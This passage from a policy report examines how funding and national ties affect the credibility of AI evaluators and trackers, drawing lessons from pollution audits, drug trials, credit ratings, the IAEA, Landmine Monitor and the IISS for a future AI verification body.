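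Some senior staff came from the AI companies. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to work at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist. Leung also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, had become interim director. These ties to the state help the institute influence policy and get information, but a rival government would cite them to discredit any accusation the institute made against it.

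The institute gives some of its government funding to outside evaluators, including METR. These grants make evaluators less dependent on private donors, but they give rival states grounds to object to the evaluators as well as the institute.

The UK institute has found unwelcome faults in its partners' models. According to Transformer, OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities that the institute discovered, and none from CAISI. This shows that the institute looks for real problems and tells the companies about them. But the companies published these findings themselves, so these cases don't show what the institute would do if a company refused. Both companies are also American, so a critical report on London-based Google DeepMind would be a better test of whether the institute can resist a British interest.

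### A Chinese counterpart

China has state-linked bodies that do similar work. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a research institute backed by the city government, runs OpenCompass, a public ranking of models. In July 2025 the laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report on seven dangers, including cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception, and AI systems that copy themselves.

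The laboratory tested both American and Chinese models. It set a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for intolerable risk. It concluded that no model had crossed a red line or the yellow line for cyberattacks, but that most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion. The summary of the results did not present them as a contest between countries, which compares well with Lutnick's statement two months later.

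The laboratory has a conflict of interest that CAISI lacks, because it develops its own family of models, called Intern, and so uses state support to score its competitors. It also has less access to foreign models than CAISI does. CAISI can download the leading Chinese models and run them on its own machines, but the leading American models are closed, so a Chinese institute has to use whatever version the companies offer to customers, with the safeguards on.

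### How each side discounts the other

Chinese readers already receive warnings about American findings. In 2026 a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese model release. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026) carried a Chinese magazine's translation of the report. The editors told readers that the text did not represent objective facts, asked them to read it critically, and argued that its talk of security threats served to persuade the American state to hold China back.

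That warning concerned a think tank, but it would work equally well against CAISI, whose parent department also administers export controls on chips. An American official could likewise answer a report from Shanghai by pointing to the city government's support. Repeating a measurement can settle a dispute over a number, but these disputes are about motives and may never end, because each government does have the interest that the other complains about.

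A finding should be discounted less when it goes against its funder's interest. China has little reason to doubt CAISI's statement that V4 Pro was cheaper than its American equivalent, and the United States would have little reason to doubt a Shanghai report that a Chinese model had dangerous skills. But a verification body can't count on getting such findings, because the accusations it must judge will usually serve the accuser's interest.

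### Joint testing

One partial answer is for several governments to run a test together. The international network of government institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a 2025 exercise, members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. The models' safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. Members also found that an AI model could not reliably grade the answers without human review.

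In the joint exercise, each institute could check answers in a language its own staff spoke, so no single government decided what counted as a failure. The members also had to agree on tasks and settings in advance, which made it harder for any one of them to choose a test that would give the result it wanted. Because both models were open-weight, no company could withdraw access during the testing.

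The joint report on Kimi K3 had fewer of these advantages. Two close allies tested a Chinese model without China's participation, and they compared it with American models under conditions that only the American companies could provide. The UK institute's name makes the report more credible than one by CAISI alone would have been, particularly to other European governments. It probably does little to persuade China, which had no say in choosing the tasks.

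## The Gujarat audit experiment and other evidence that the payer affects the finding

The AI cases include many conflicts of interest but few measurements of their effect on findings. Researchers in older fields have measured such effects, usually by comparing reports on the same thing from people who were paid differently. The most useful study comes from Gujarat, a state in western India, where four economists changed how pollution auditors got their work and their pay, then checked the auditors' readings.

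### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered industrial plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in water and air, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict on paper, since an audit firm could not keep the same client for more than three years in a row and the regulator could bar a firm that filed false reports.

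The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the system produced unreliable data (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

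The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The economists put about half of them, chosen at random, into a new system for 2009 and 2010, and the others went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The economists assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said.
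- Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. The economists called this a back-check.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

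Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants in the old system, whose auditors had not been warned. The economists could then compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings that fell just under the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
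| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Average gap between auditors' readings and back-checks, in standard deviations | 0.30 too low | 0.09 too low |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles (soot and dust) in boiler smoke, while 59% of the back-checks found levels above it.

Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when a back-check would happen, so a plant could have run its filters only on the day of the audit, and an honest auditor would have recorded a low reading. But plants in both groups knew their audit dates, so this cannot easily explain why auditors in the new system were so much more accurate. It also doesn't explain why so many of the old system's readings fell just under the limit.

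Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time: 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the economists had assigned them to the plant. The same comparison using the gap between audit readings and back-checks gave a result in the same direction, but it was less certain. The same firms reported differently depending on the terms, so the new system did not work only by attracting more honest firms. This is a reason not to rely on an evaluator's good character, which is much of what the public can rely on when an AI company hires one.

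About six months after the last audit visits, the economists measured pollution at the plants again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants had cut back. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants were the most likely to be penalized if auditors reported accurately. The regulator threatened to close or disconnect more than 70% of plants it found at over ten times the limit, but fewer than 10% of those that exceeded the limit by less than half. Accurate reports reduced pollution where penalties were likely, so a verification body whose findings had no consequences should not expect the same response.

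J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the fall as 28% for air and water pollutants. J-PAL is the four economists' research network, and its summary slightly overstates the result, because the fall in air pollution alone was small enough to be due to chance.

### Which parts of the package made the difference

The Gujarat experiment does not isolate the effect of payment, so it does not prove that auditors lie because the plant pays them. Random assignment, central payment and back-checks all began together, and the economists had too few plants to test each part separately. They also doubted that some parts would work alone, because paying auditors from a central pool would achieve little if plants could still pick a lenient one, and without back-checks a plant could bribe its auditor.

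The bonus for accuracy began a year later, which gives some idea of its separate effect. Reported pollution in the new system fell through the first year as plants cleaned up, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. There was no such jump in the old system. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the economists did not choose at random who received it. They also showed auditors their first-year scores, so the auditors may have responded partly to learning how closely they were being checked.

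There is weaker evidence that back-checks had a separate effect. Auditors seemed to report more accurately for old-system clients after learning that a college had just back-checked one of them. The economists could rule out extra income alone as the reason auditors became honest, because firms working under both systems had that income throughout and still underreported for the clients who paid them directly.

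A companion paper, *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), found that some auditors performed well even under the old system. It suggested that they survived because their good reputation protected certain clients from the regulator. The plants they audited incurred fewer costly penalties. Reputation can therefore support honest work even when the client pays, but in Gujarat it did not support enough of it to make the system reliable.

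In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state, using software that gives neither the auditors nor the regulator any choice. Plants still pay for their audits, at a fixed price. The state apparently thought plants could keep paying as long as they couldn't choose their auditors. The experiment doesn't show whether audits under this version are as accurate as those it studied, and its results cover only two years. Duflo and colleagues warned that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

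The old Gujarat system most resembles an AI company hiring an evaluator that it can replace next time. But Google cannot dismiss a tracker such as Epoch AI for an unwelcome estimate of its computing power, and outsiders can look at the data behind the estimate, whereas the Gujarat reports went only to the plant and the regulator. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that trackers falsify numbers for the companies they cover, but more reason to worry about work that those companies commission.

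Back-checks are more relevant to trackers than payment is, because they exposed errors regardless of cause. Similar checks would be easy for a data center that a satellite can photograph, but very hard for chips that a government has hidden. Readings clustered just below a limit would be a weaker warning sign in AI than in Gujarat, because a developer can plan the size of a training run quite precisely. If an agreement capped runs at 10²⁶ operations, many honest developers might stop just short of it.

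### Drug trials

Medicine has much more data, though less of it comes from experiments. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that had compared studies of drugs and medical devices by who paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely to report results in favor of its product, and 1.34 times as likely to draw favorable conclusions. If half of the independently funded studies favored a product, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. (One of the five authors was Lisa Bero, whose views on nonfinancial interests appeared earlier, so the review is not independent support for her other work.)

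The sponsored studies did as well as the others on the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often. Someone who read only the methods section would have missed this problem, and a tracker's methods page may likewise not show whether funding affects its findings.

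Companies might sponsor trials of better drugs, or compare them with weaker ones. To separate these choices from the effect of funding, Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, collected trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics in which different sponsors had tested the same drugs against each other. For example, Wyeth made the antidepressant Effexor and paid for 14 trials comparing it with Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved in the trial.

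Most of that difference came from which trials were published. Manufacturers' trials were more likely to be published if the manufacturer's drug did well, and the effect shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. She found no sign that sponsors had skewed the measurable features of the trials, such as dose or length. The effect was also smaller after 2005, when medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, which makes a missing result easier to notice. Other norms changed in the same years, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

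This evidence is relevant to AI because a company can benefit from influence over a measurement even if no one reports a false number. Arena's private tests and the companies' right to withdraw quietly from METR's 2026 study both allow bad results to go unpublished. A tracker that covers every large model or data center it can find has fewer chances to leave something out, and readers can often spot a gap in a public table but not in private reports to clients.

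Shared funding may reduce the payer's effect on the finding, though the evidence is limited. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials funded entirely by industry favored the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of trials funded jointly by industry and others. This difference could also arise if companies seek partners mainly for trials they are less sure about.

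Sponsors do not always gain from a favorable result. Among animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, 47% of those funded by industry were favorable, compared with 72% of the others, according to *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*. The difference could be due to chance, but a company about to spend heavily on human trials would plausibly want an accurate answer first, as SemiAnalysis's customers do before they buy chips.

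### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors once paid for the ratings, but now the borrowers, called issuers, usually do. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974. Between those years, the two agencies often rated the same bond, with issuers paying Moody's and investors paying S&P.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's ratings with Moody's as a benchmark. While investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P gave lower ratings. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The rise occurred only for bonds that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality, where S&P had more to gain from a generous rating or the issuer had more need of one. A general change in S&P's standards is therefore a less likely explanation.

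A higher rating may still be accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that issuer-paid agencies became more accurate and quicker than investor-paid ones at predicting defaults. If so, S&P's earlier ratings may have been too harsh. More recent comparisons are also inconclusive. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found S&P stricter and more accurate than the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones, but found Fitch, another issuer-paid agency, less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate.

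Jiang and colleagues' study is good evidence that changing the payer changed the ratings, but weaker evidence that it made them worse. Similarly, an AI evaluator could give higher scores to companies that pay for tests partly because those companies may explain their models better or provide more access, which could make the scores more accurate. Credit ratings can eventually be checked against whether the borrower repays or defaults, but estimates of hidden chips have no equivalent check.

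This dispute has little bearing on donor-funded trackers, which don't charge the companies they measure or most of their readers. It is more relevant to SemiAnalysis, which sells to both groups.

### Disclosing the conflict

Epoch AI and METR rely heavily on disclosing their conflicts of interest. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can backfire. People told about an adviser's conflict generally discounted the advice too little. Some advisers also gave more biased advice after disclosing, apparently because they felt the warning made bias more morally acceptable and because they exaggerated to offset the discount they expected.

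Suppose a jar holds $10 in coins and an adviser earns more if a client guesses high. Without disclosure, the adviser might say $12. After disclosing, the adviser says $15 and the client cautiously takes off 10%, guessing $13.50. The client now knows about the conflict and is further from the truth. (These figures are invented.)

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same three researchers, tested both explanations for the advisers' behavior. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, found in six further experiments that disclosure could lower people's trust in advice but still increase the pressure to follow it, because refusing would now seem to deny the adviser a known benefit.

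Later studies disagree about how far these results apply outside the laboratory. Some experiments suggest that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduce the harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, questioned these results, arguing that the experiments made it unrealistically clear that the person disclosing was lying on purpose. Cain had helped to establish the position he was defending, but Deck and Tracy give it some support in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*. They gave advisers a reputation to protect and concluded that mandatory disclosure could still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

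Someone reading a public database feels little social pressure to please its author, so that part of the problem probably doesn't apply. An analyst could still exaggerate an estimate that depends on judgment, such as the share of a factory's chips that work, but would find it harder to exaggerate a score that others can reproduce. The larger worry for trackers is that readers won't discount enough. A reader who sees a note that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath still doesn't know whether to take two points off an OpenAI score, or ten, or none. Epoch AI later broke down scores by whether OpenAI held the solutions, which is more useful for judging how much to discount.

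### Evidence from AI itself

Nobody appears to have tested whether the payer affects the findings of AI evaluations, as these researchers did for pollution, drugs and bonds. The FrontierMath breakdown is one of the closest attempts, but it tests the effect of OpenAI's access to solutions rather than its funding. The 2025 audit of Arena predates Arena's paid evaluations.

A gap between a developer's own score and an outside one, like that between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's FrontierMath scores for o3, can appear even when everyone is honest, so it is a less reliable measure of the payer's influence than it looks. A developer usually knows best how to run its own model, and an outsider who gives the model less computing time or a worse prompt will tend to get a lower score. The outside tester may also have an interest in a low score, as critics say CAISI does.

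Scores can differ slightly even when the same organization runs the tests, as with CAISI's two ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2. A study would need many comparisons to show convincingly that funding caused a gap of a few points.

Oostrom's method could be used to test whether the payer affects AI benchmark results. AI companies publish tables comparing their new models to competitors' models, so the same two models often appear in tables from several companies and from outsiders. A researcher could collect all the published comparisons of each pair on the same benchmark and see whether a model does better when its own maker reports the score. The researcher would also have to count the benchmarks each company left out, since most of the effect in drug trials came from results that were never published.

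## How treaty bodies and monitors handle outside sources: the IAEA, Landmine Monitor and the IISS

A government accused based on an outside source usually asks who is behind that source. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses outside information to decide what to ask a government, and looks for other evidence before going further. Landmine Monitor has no formal powers and gets much of its funding from governments, but it still names governments that break the Mine Ban Treaty. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) is a London think tank whose military data journalists often cite. It reportedly took large undisclosed payments from Bahrain's rulers, but there is little sign that people stopped using its figures.

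### How outside information reaches the IAEA

The IAEA checks that countries with peaceful nuclear programs do not use their nuclear material to make weapons. Its authority comes from a safeguards agreement with each country. According to the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), a "comprehensive" agreement gives the agency the right and the obligation to verify that a country's declarations are correct and complete. Inspectors can test whether a declaration is correct by visiting the sites it lists, but they need other information to learn whether it is complete.

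In 1991 the agency used everything available to it to check Iraq's declarations. It also set up a unit to analyze open sources and told its Board of Governors, the member states that oversee it, that it was using public information and information that governments had gathered by their own means. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) recounts this history and describes two kinds of outside information:

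- Open sources include company reports, scientific papers, patents, trade news and satellite images. In 2014 the agency had contracts with about 20 commercial suppliers of images.
- Third-party information is whatever a state, organization or individual voluntarily tells the agency about another state. It can include intelligence.

An AI tracker's public database would be an open source, while a private warning from the tracker to inspectors would be third-party information. An accused government could check the database for mistakes but might never see the warning.

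Outside information goes through several steps at the IAEA:

1. Staff with the right expertise judge whether the source is credible, whether the technical details are accurate and whether the information matters for safeguards.
2. A team responsible for that country compares it with everything else the agency knows.
3. If the concern remains, the agency raises it with the country first.
4. The agency may send a letter asking for clarification, inspect a site, or use "complementary access", a broader right to visit places that some countries have granted it.
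5. Managers, a departmental committee and a quality-control section review the team's evaluation of the country.

The IAEA said it could resolve most of these concerns. It admitted that some third-party information had not been credible, while other information had proved accurate.

The IAEA gives a reputable scientific journal as its example of a credible open source. Reputation is a reasonable first test for a physics paper, but inspectors could not use it to learn who had paid for an estimate of a country's chips. Later steps, such as site visits, matter more because they can show whether a source was right, regardless of its bias or reputation.

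Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, told Gevorgyan for *IAEA safeguards under pressure* (2026) that the agency cannot independently verify intelligence. In his view, intelligence may justify questions after detailed scrutiny, but the agency needs more evidence before taking further action.

The agency can also demand a special inspection when the information it has, including from routine inspections, is not enough for it to do its job, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper that proposes a similar body for AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that the IAEA demanded one in North Korea in the 1990s after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium production. North Korea later withdrew from the nuclear treaty, which shows that even a well-founded demand does not guarantee access.

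### Why some member states objected

The Carnegie Endowment (2014) reported that governments, especially Russia, had asked since 2012 whether third-party information would make IAEA safeguards biased and subjective. Some also doubted that the agency could collect and vet so much data.

Iran made the more basic objection that "merely forwarding some papers" based on fabricated intelligence did not entitle the agency to make its requests or oblige Iran to consider them. An article in the journal Russia in Global Affairs quoted this and added that the board had based almost all of its findings of safeguards violations on third-party information. Another critic, in a statement published by Iran Watch, said that such information "is not a reliable source" for the agency's conclusions.

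The IAEA calls third-party information "a very small part" of what it has. Each year it receives around 700,000 entries from countries' own nuclear accounts and about 2,100 further declarations. Third-party information could still be important, since one tip can lead to a case that the routine entries would never have raised. A verification body for AI could likewise get nearly all its data from the parties and still depend on outsiders for its most serious accusations.

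The critics have a point about selection, because corroboration can expose a false tip but can't make up for information that nobody sends. A government that passes on intelligence only about its rivals could direct inspectors' attention unfairly even if all of it were accurate. A tracker that covers one country's data centers better than another's could unintentionally have the same effect.

Rauf also described a dispute over who had paid for the agency's methods. The agency had begun planning its checks around a country's whole nuclear program rather than each facility separately. Much of the support for this approach came from the United States, where nuclear weapons laboratories funded related projects, and it became an issue in the US rivalry with Russia.

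The agency answered its critics with six technical meetings in 2014 and the long supplementary document. It promised to treat all countries consistently and add no new obligations, but the argument continued. *Lexical History of the State level Concept* (2020), a history from a Vienna research center, was still intended to remove "toxic elements" from the debate, including challenges to the agency's objectivity. Russia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations later said that Russia was still waiting for a comprehensive report on the approach.

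Better procedures may never satisfy a government that distrusts the countries that supplied the information, but they let other governments judge whether the agency acted fairly. Iran's objection is easier to prevent, because an agreement can state from the start that outside information is a valid reason to ask a question or request a visit.

### Landmine Monitor

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its parties to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of nonprofits that won the Nobel Peace Prize that year, created Landmine Monitor in 1998 to track whether governments keep their promises. The campaign's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) calls the project the "de facto monitoring regime" for the treaty, but adds that it is not a technical verification system or formal inspection regime. The Monitor's researchers work mainly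 from public information.

The Monitor has influence but no official powers, so governments can cite its reports or ignore them. The ICBL-CMC, the merged campaign against landmines and cluster bombs, released the Monitor's 2025 report on the opening day of the treaty's annual meeting, where the campaign also addressed governments (ICBL-CMC, 2025). UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, held the launch (UNIDIR, 2025).

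The 2025 edition of Landmine Monitor lists ten public donors: Australia, Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Luxembourg, Norway, Switzerland, the United States and the Holy See. All except the United States belong to the Mine Ban Treaty, so nine of the ten fund the organization that measures them. The report also thanks private donors without naming them. According to the report, supporters are not responsible for its content and do not necessarily endorse it.

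According to a note in the list, American money was specifically for research on contamination, casualties, clearance, risk education, help for victims and funding, so it did not pay for research to identify governments that use or make mines. This detail is more useful than names alone, although money for one part of a report can free other money for the rest. The list gives no amounts, so readers cannot tell whether one government pays for most of the work.

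The Monitor asks governments and others for comments, clarifications and corrections, and says it continually updates its information. An accused government can therefore reply, but the invitation includes no deadline and no promise to print the reply beside the accusation.

The Monitor's unfavorable findings about its donors and their allies are the best evidence that donors do not control what it concludes. The 2026 edition, published on 24 November, found Ukraine in violation of the treaty. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) quoted its conclusion that Ukraine had been using and producing antipersonnel mines, including 3D-printed ones. The same edition listed the United States as "possibly" a new user of mines.

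Most of the governments on the 2025 donor list support Ukraine in its war with Russia, so the finding went against their political interests. The American case is weaker evidence because the Monitor did not claim to be certain and the United States, which is not a member of the treaty, had no obligation to break. Monitor staff have also publicly criticized American funding decisions. Ruth Bottomley, who leads its research on funding, told UN News (2025) that a US freeze had halted some mine-clearance programs and ended others.

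The Monitor has another conflict of interest, because it belongs to a campaign that wants more countries to join the treaty and more money for clearing mines. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) publicized the latest findings, but the organization also helped found the campaign and sits on the committee that reviews the Monitor's content. Two other members, DanChurchAid and Humanity & Inclusion, run mine-action programs, so they could benefit if a report persuades governments to fund more of this work. The campaign's aims are plain to readers, though, and the treaty's members share its opposition to mines. An AI tracker that campaigned for a limit on computing power would find it harder to persuade a government that opposed the limit.

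The Monitor can accuse Ukraine directly partly because the accusation carries no automatic penalty and does not compel the other parties to act. Nor did they have to vote on it first. The Monitor's influence comes from publicity, which did not stop Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland from leaving the treaty. If a finding of breach in an AI agreement led to sanctions, governments would probably demand more control over who makes such findings.

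### The IISS and Bahrain

The IISS publishes *The Military Balance*, an annual report on countries' troops, weapons and defense spending. It also runs the Manama Dialogue, a security conference in Bahrain. In December 2016, the campaign group Bahrain Watch and The Guardian cited leaked documents in reporting that the institute had secretly received £25 million from Bahrain's royal family.

Al Jazeera's *UK think-tank probed for accepting secret Bahrain funds* (2016) reported that Bahrain began funding the IISS in October 2010 under a secret agreement and that the funding came to about $7.6 million a year. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, confirmed that it was investigating a complaint about whether the funding had compromised the institute's independence.

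Estimates of how much the IISS relied on Bahraini money differ. Middle East Eye, citing The Guardian, put it at a quarter of the institute's total income. *The IISS The Myth and Ethics of Think Tank Independence*, published in Jadaliyya, gives the Bahrain Watch researchers' figure of one third. The figures may cover different years or count income differently, but either share is large enough to make the conflict of interest serious.

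The institute maintained that it "owes no allegiance to any government, or to any political or other organisation." That may have been true of its staff, but readers could not learn from this statement how much Bahrain paid or what the secret agreement required. The secrecy itself did damage, as it did with OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, because readers who discover one hidden payment have reason to wonder whether there are others.

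The reports did not show that Bahrain had changed any of the institute's military figures. The Middle East Eye columnist who questioned the institute's independence said nobody he had spoken to disputed that its research was first-class. The risk would vary with the subject, since Bahrain would have little reason to care about a count of Peru's tanks but might care about a count of its own forces or those of Iran, its regional rival.

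Newspapers still cite *The Military Balance*, and nobody appears to have measured whether the revelations reduced its use. Few organizations count the forces of so many countries, so editors would have had trouble replacing it. Continued use is therefore weak evidence that readers thought the data was unbiased. It is also a poor guide to how a treaty body would react, because an accused government would bring up the scandal.

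### What AI verification proposals say about outside data

Published plans for checking compliance with AI agreements mostly use outside information to find places to inspect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that news reports, social media posts and satellite images could point to hidden data centers, which inspectors would then visit. It also suggests using public statements and private documents from companies that supply data centers. Its entry on open-source information sets no test for who paid for that information.

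*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends using satellite images, energy monitoring and whistleblowers. It calls for legal protection for whistleblowers, which addresses pressure on people inside an AI project but not payments to outside analysts. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections can often replace verification technology that does not exist yet. If so, inspectors could use outside data mainly as leads, and the data supplier's independence would matter less.

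*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the IAEA as its model and includes open-source intelligence among the methods worth copying. It describes the agency's system as credible and independent but says little about the long dispute over biased information. An AI body that copied these methods would probably face the same dispute.

The draft agreement that cites the North Korean case comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence. Under the agreement, the United States and China would each verify compliance independently, using their own intelligence services and unfiltered information from the treaty's technical body, so neither would have to trust the other's sources. But smaller members without strong intelligence services would have to rely on the technical body or on one of the two powers.

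*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Six include satellite surveillance, five include whistleblower protection, and two have no measure for finding hidden computing power. The paper's list of detection methods has no category for independent trackers. Its categories may hide some measures, since one of the eight proposals, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, discusses open-source information.

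Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless rely on a tracker, Epoch AI, for their own argument. Epoch AI estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and had traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this leaves room for hidden facilities.

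The remainder is much less certain than the worldwide total. If the total were 5% too high and the traced figure were right, the remainder would be about 3.5 million chips instead of 4.5 million, or 22% less. A government accused of hiding some of those chips would therefore want to examine both Epoch AI's method and its finances. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility and leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, so they do not address whether a government would accept Epoch AI's figures.

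None of these plans appears to specify whether a tracker must disclose its funding, whether an accused government may challenge the tracker's independence, or what happens when a tracker also works for an AI company. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that industry could gain too much influence over an AI agency itself, but an honest agency could still receive biased data.

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) give the most attention to who pays for monitoring. They propose an international group, independent of AI developers and of any single country, to watch for AI systems that escape human control. They consider sustained funding from outside the industry the most valuable structural change. The group would provide early warning rather than judge whether a country has broken a treaty, but a treaty body could adopt the same funding rule.

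They suggest that philanthropists could fund the group now. A rule against industry money would then need to specify whether it covers donors who own shares in AI companies, as some of the field's main donors do.

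## What the cases share, and rules that would make tracker findings usable by a verification body

Each organization in this table has a conflict of interest through at least two of the six channels. A dash means there is no known evidence of a conflict, though one may still exist.

| Organization | Payment by measured parties | Ownership | In-kind support and access | Donors' holdings | Personal ties and staff shares | National interest |
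|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Four AI companies are clients | Owns AI and chip shares | Credits from xAI; early access from OpenAI | Main donors have Anthropic shares | Two staff members planned an AI start-up while employed | Weak: US or UK base |
| METR | Refuses it | – | Free tokens; needs consent to see unreleased models | One donor has Anthropic shares | Friends at AI companies | Weak: some UK government money |
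| Apollo Research | Charges for evaluations | Can now sell shares, but not to companies it evaluates | Needs consent to see unreleased models | – | Recuses staff with a financial interest | Weak: US or UK base |
| Arena | AI companies are its customers | – | Needs unreleased models to attract visitors | – | – | Weak: US base |
| Scale AI | AI developers buy its data | Meta holds 49% | – | – | Founder works for Meta and sits on Scale AI's board | Works with CAISI |
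| SemiAnalysis | Chip makers are customers | – | Hardware from Nvidia and AMD | – | Founder has stakes in companies it rates | Weak: US base |
| CAISI | – | – | Needs consent to see unreleased models | – | – | Strong: its department runs export controls |
| UK AI Security Institute | OpenAI and others add to its grant program | – | Needs consent to see unreleased models | – | Senior staff came from AI companies | Strong: its government wants investment |

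An organization that refuses one source of funding often becomes more dependent on another. METR refuses company money, so it relies on donors. The government institutes need neither, but they answer to a state. A verification body that accepted findings only from organizations without conflicts of interest would have no findings to use, so it has to decide which conflicts it can tolerate for which purpose.

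Sources can also share a conflict of interest. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. Developers ran 68% of them internally. The outside evaluators' funding came repeatedly from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders, and was more concentrated than chance would explain. Two evaluators who agree may therefore have the same funder.

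### Where disclosure is enough

Disclosure works when readers can use the disclosed fact to check or correct the finding. Once Epoch AI said which FrontierMath solutions OpenAI held, readers could compare OpenAI's scores with and without those problems. The free hardware behind InferenceX is similarly tolerable because anyone with the same chips can rerun the test. Disclosure also works for a client's payment if the tracker publishes the amount and the payment is a small part of the tracker's income.

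Disclosure is not enough when a conflict of interest affects something readers never see. METR disclosed that companies could leave its 2026 study without public notice, but readers still don't know whether any did. Only a change in the terms of access would fix that. Meta's ownership of nearly half of Scale AI is public, but readers can't rerun Scale AI's private tests, so either the owner has to change or someone else has to hold the tests. Epoch AI's reliance on Coefficient Giving is also public, but Epoch AI would still need another donor to reduce it.

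National interest hardly needs disclosing, since readers already know which government CAISI works for. A measurement by someone who answers to a different government helps more than disclosure does.

### AEF-1 and *Frontier AI Auditing*

Eight organizations, including METR and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on shared standards. The first is called AEF-1. SecureBio, which helped write it, describes how it applies the main terms:

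- It discloses whether it received funding for an assessment, along with other potential conflicts.
- It accepts no funding that depends on the results.
- AI developers have no organizational or financial control over its assessments.
- It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports.
- Developers may identify confidential business information for removal, but can't remove results to hide poor performance.
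- If it removes something, it says whether the removal materially affects its conclusions.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem (2026)* adds that the forum's conditions also cover recusal.

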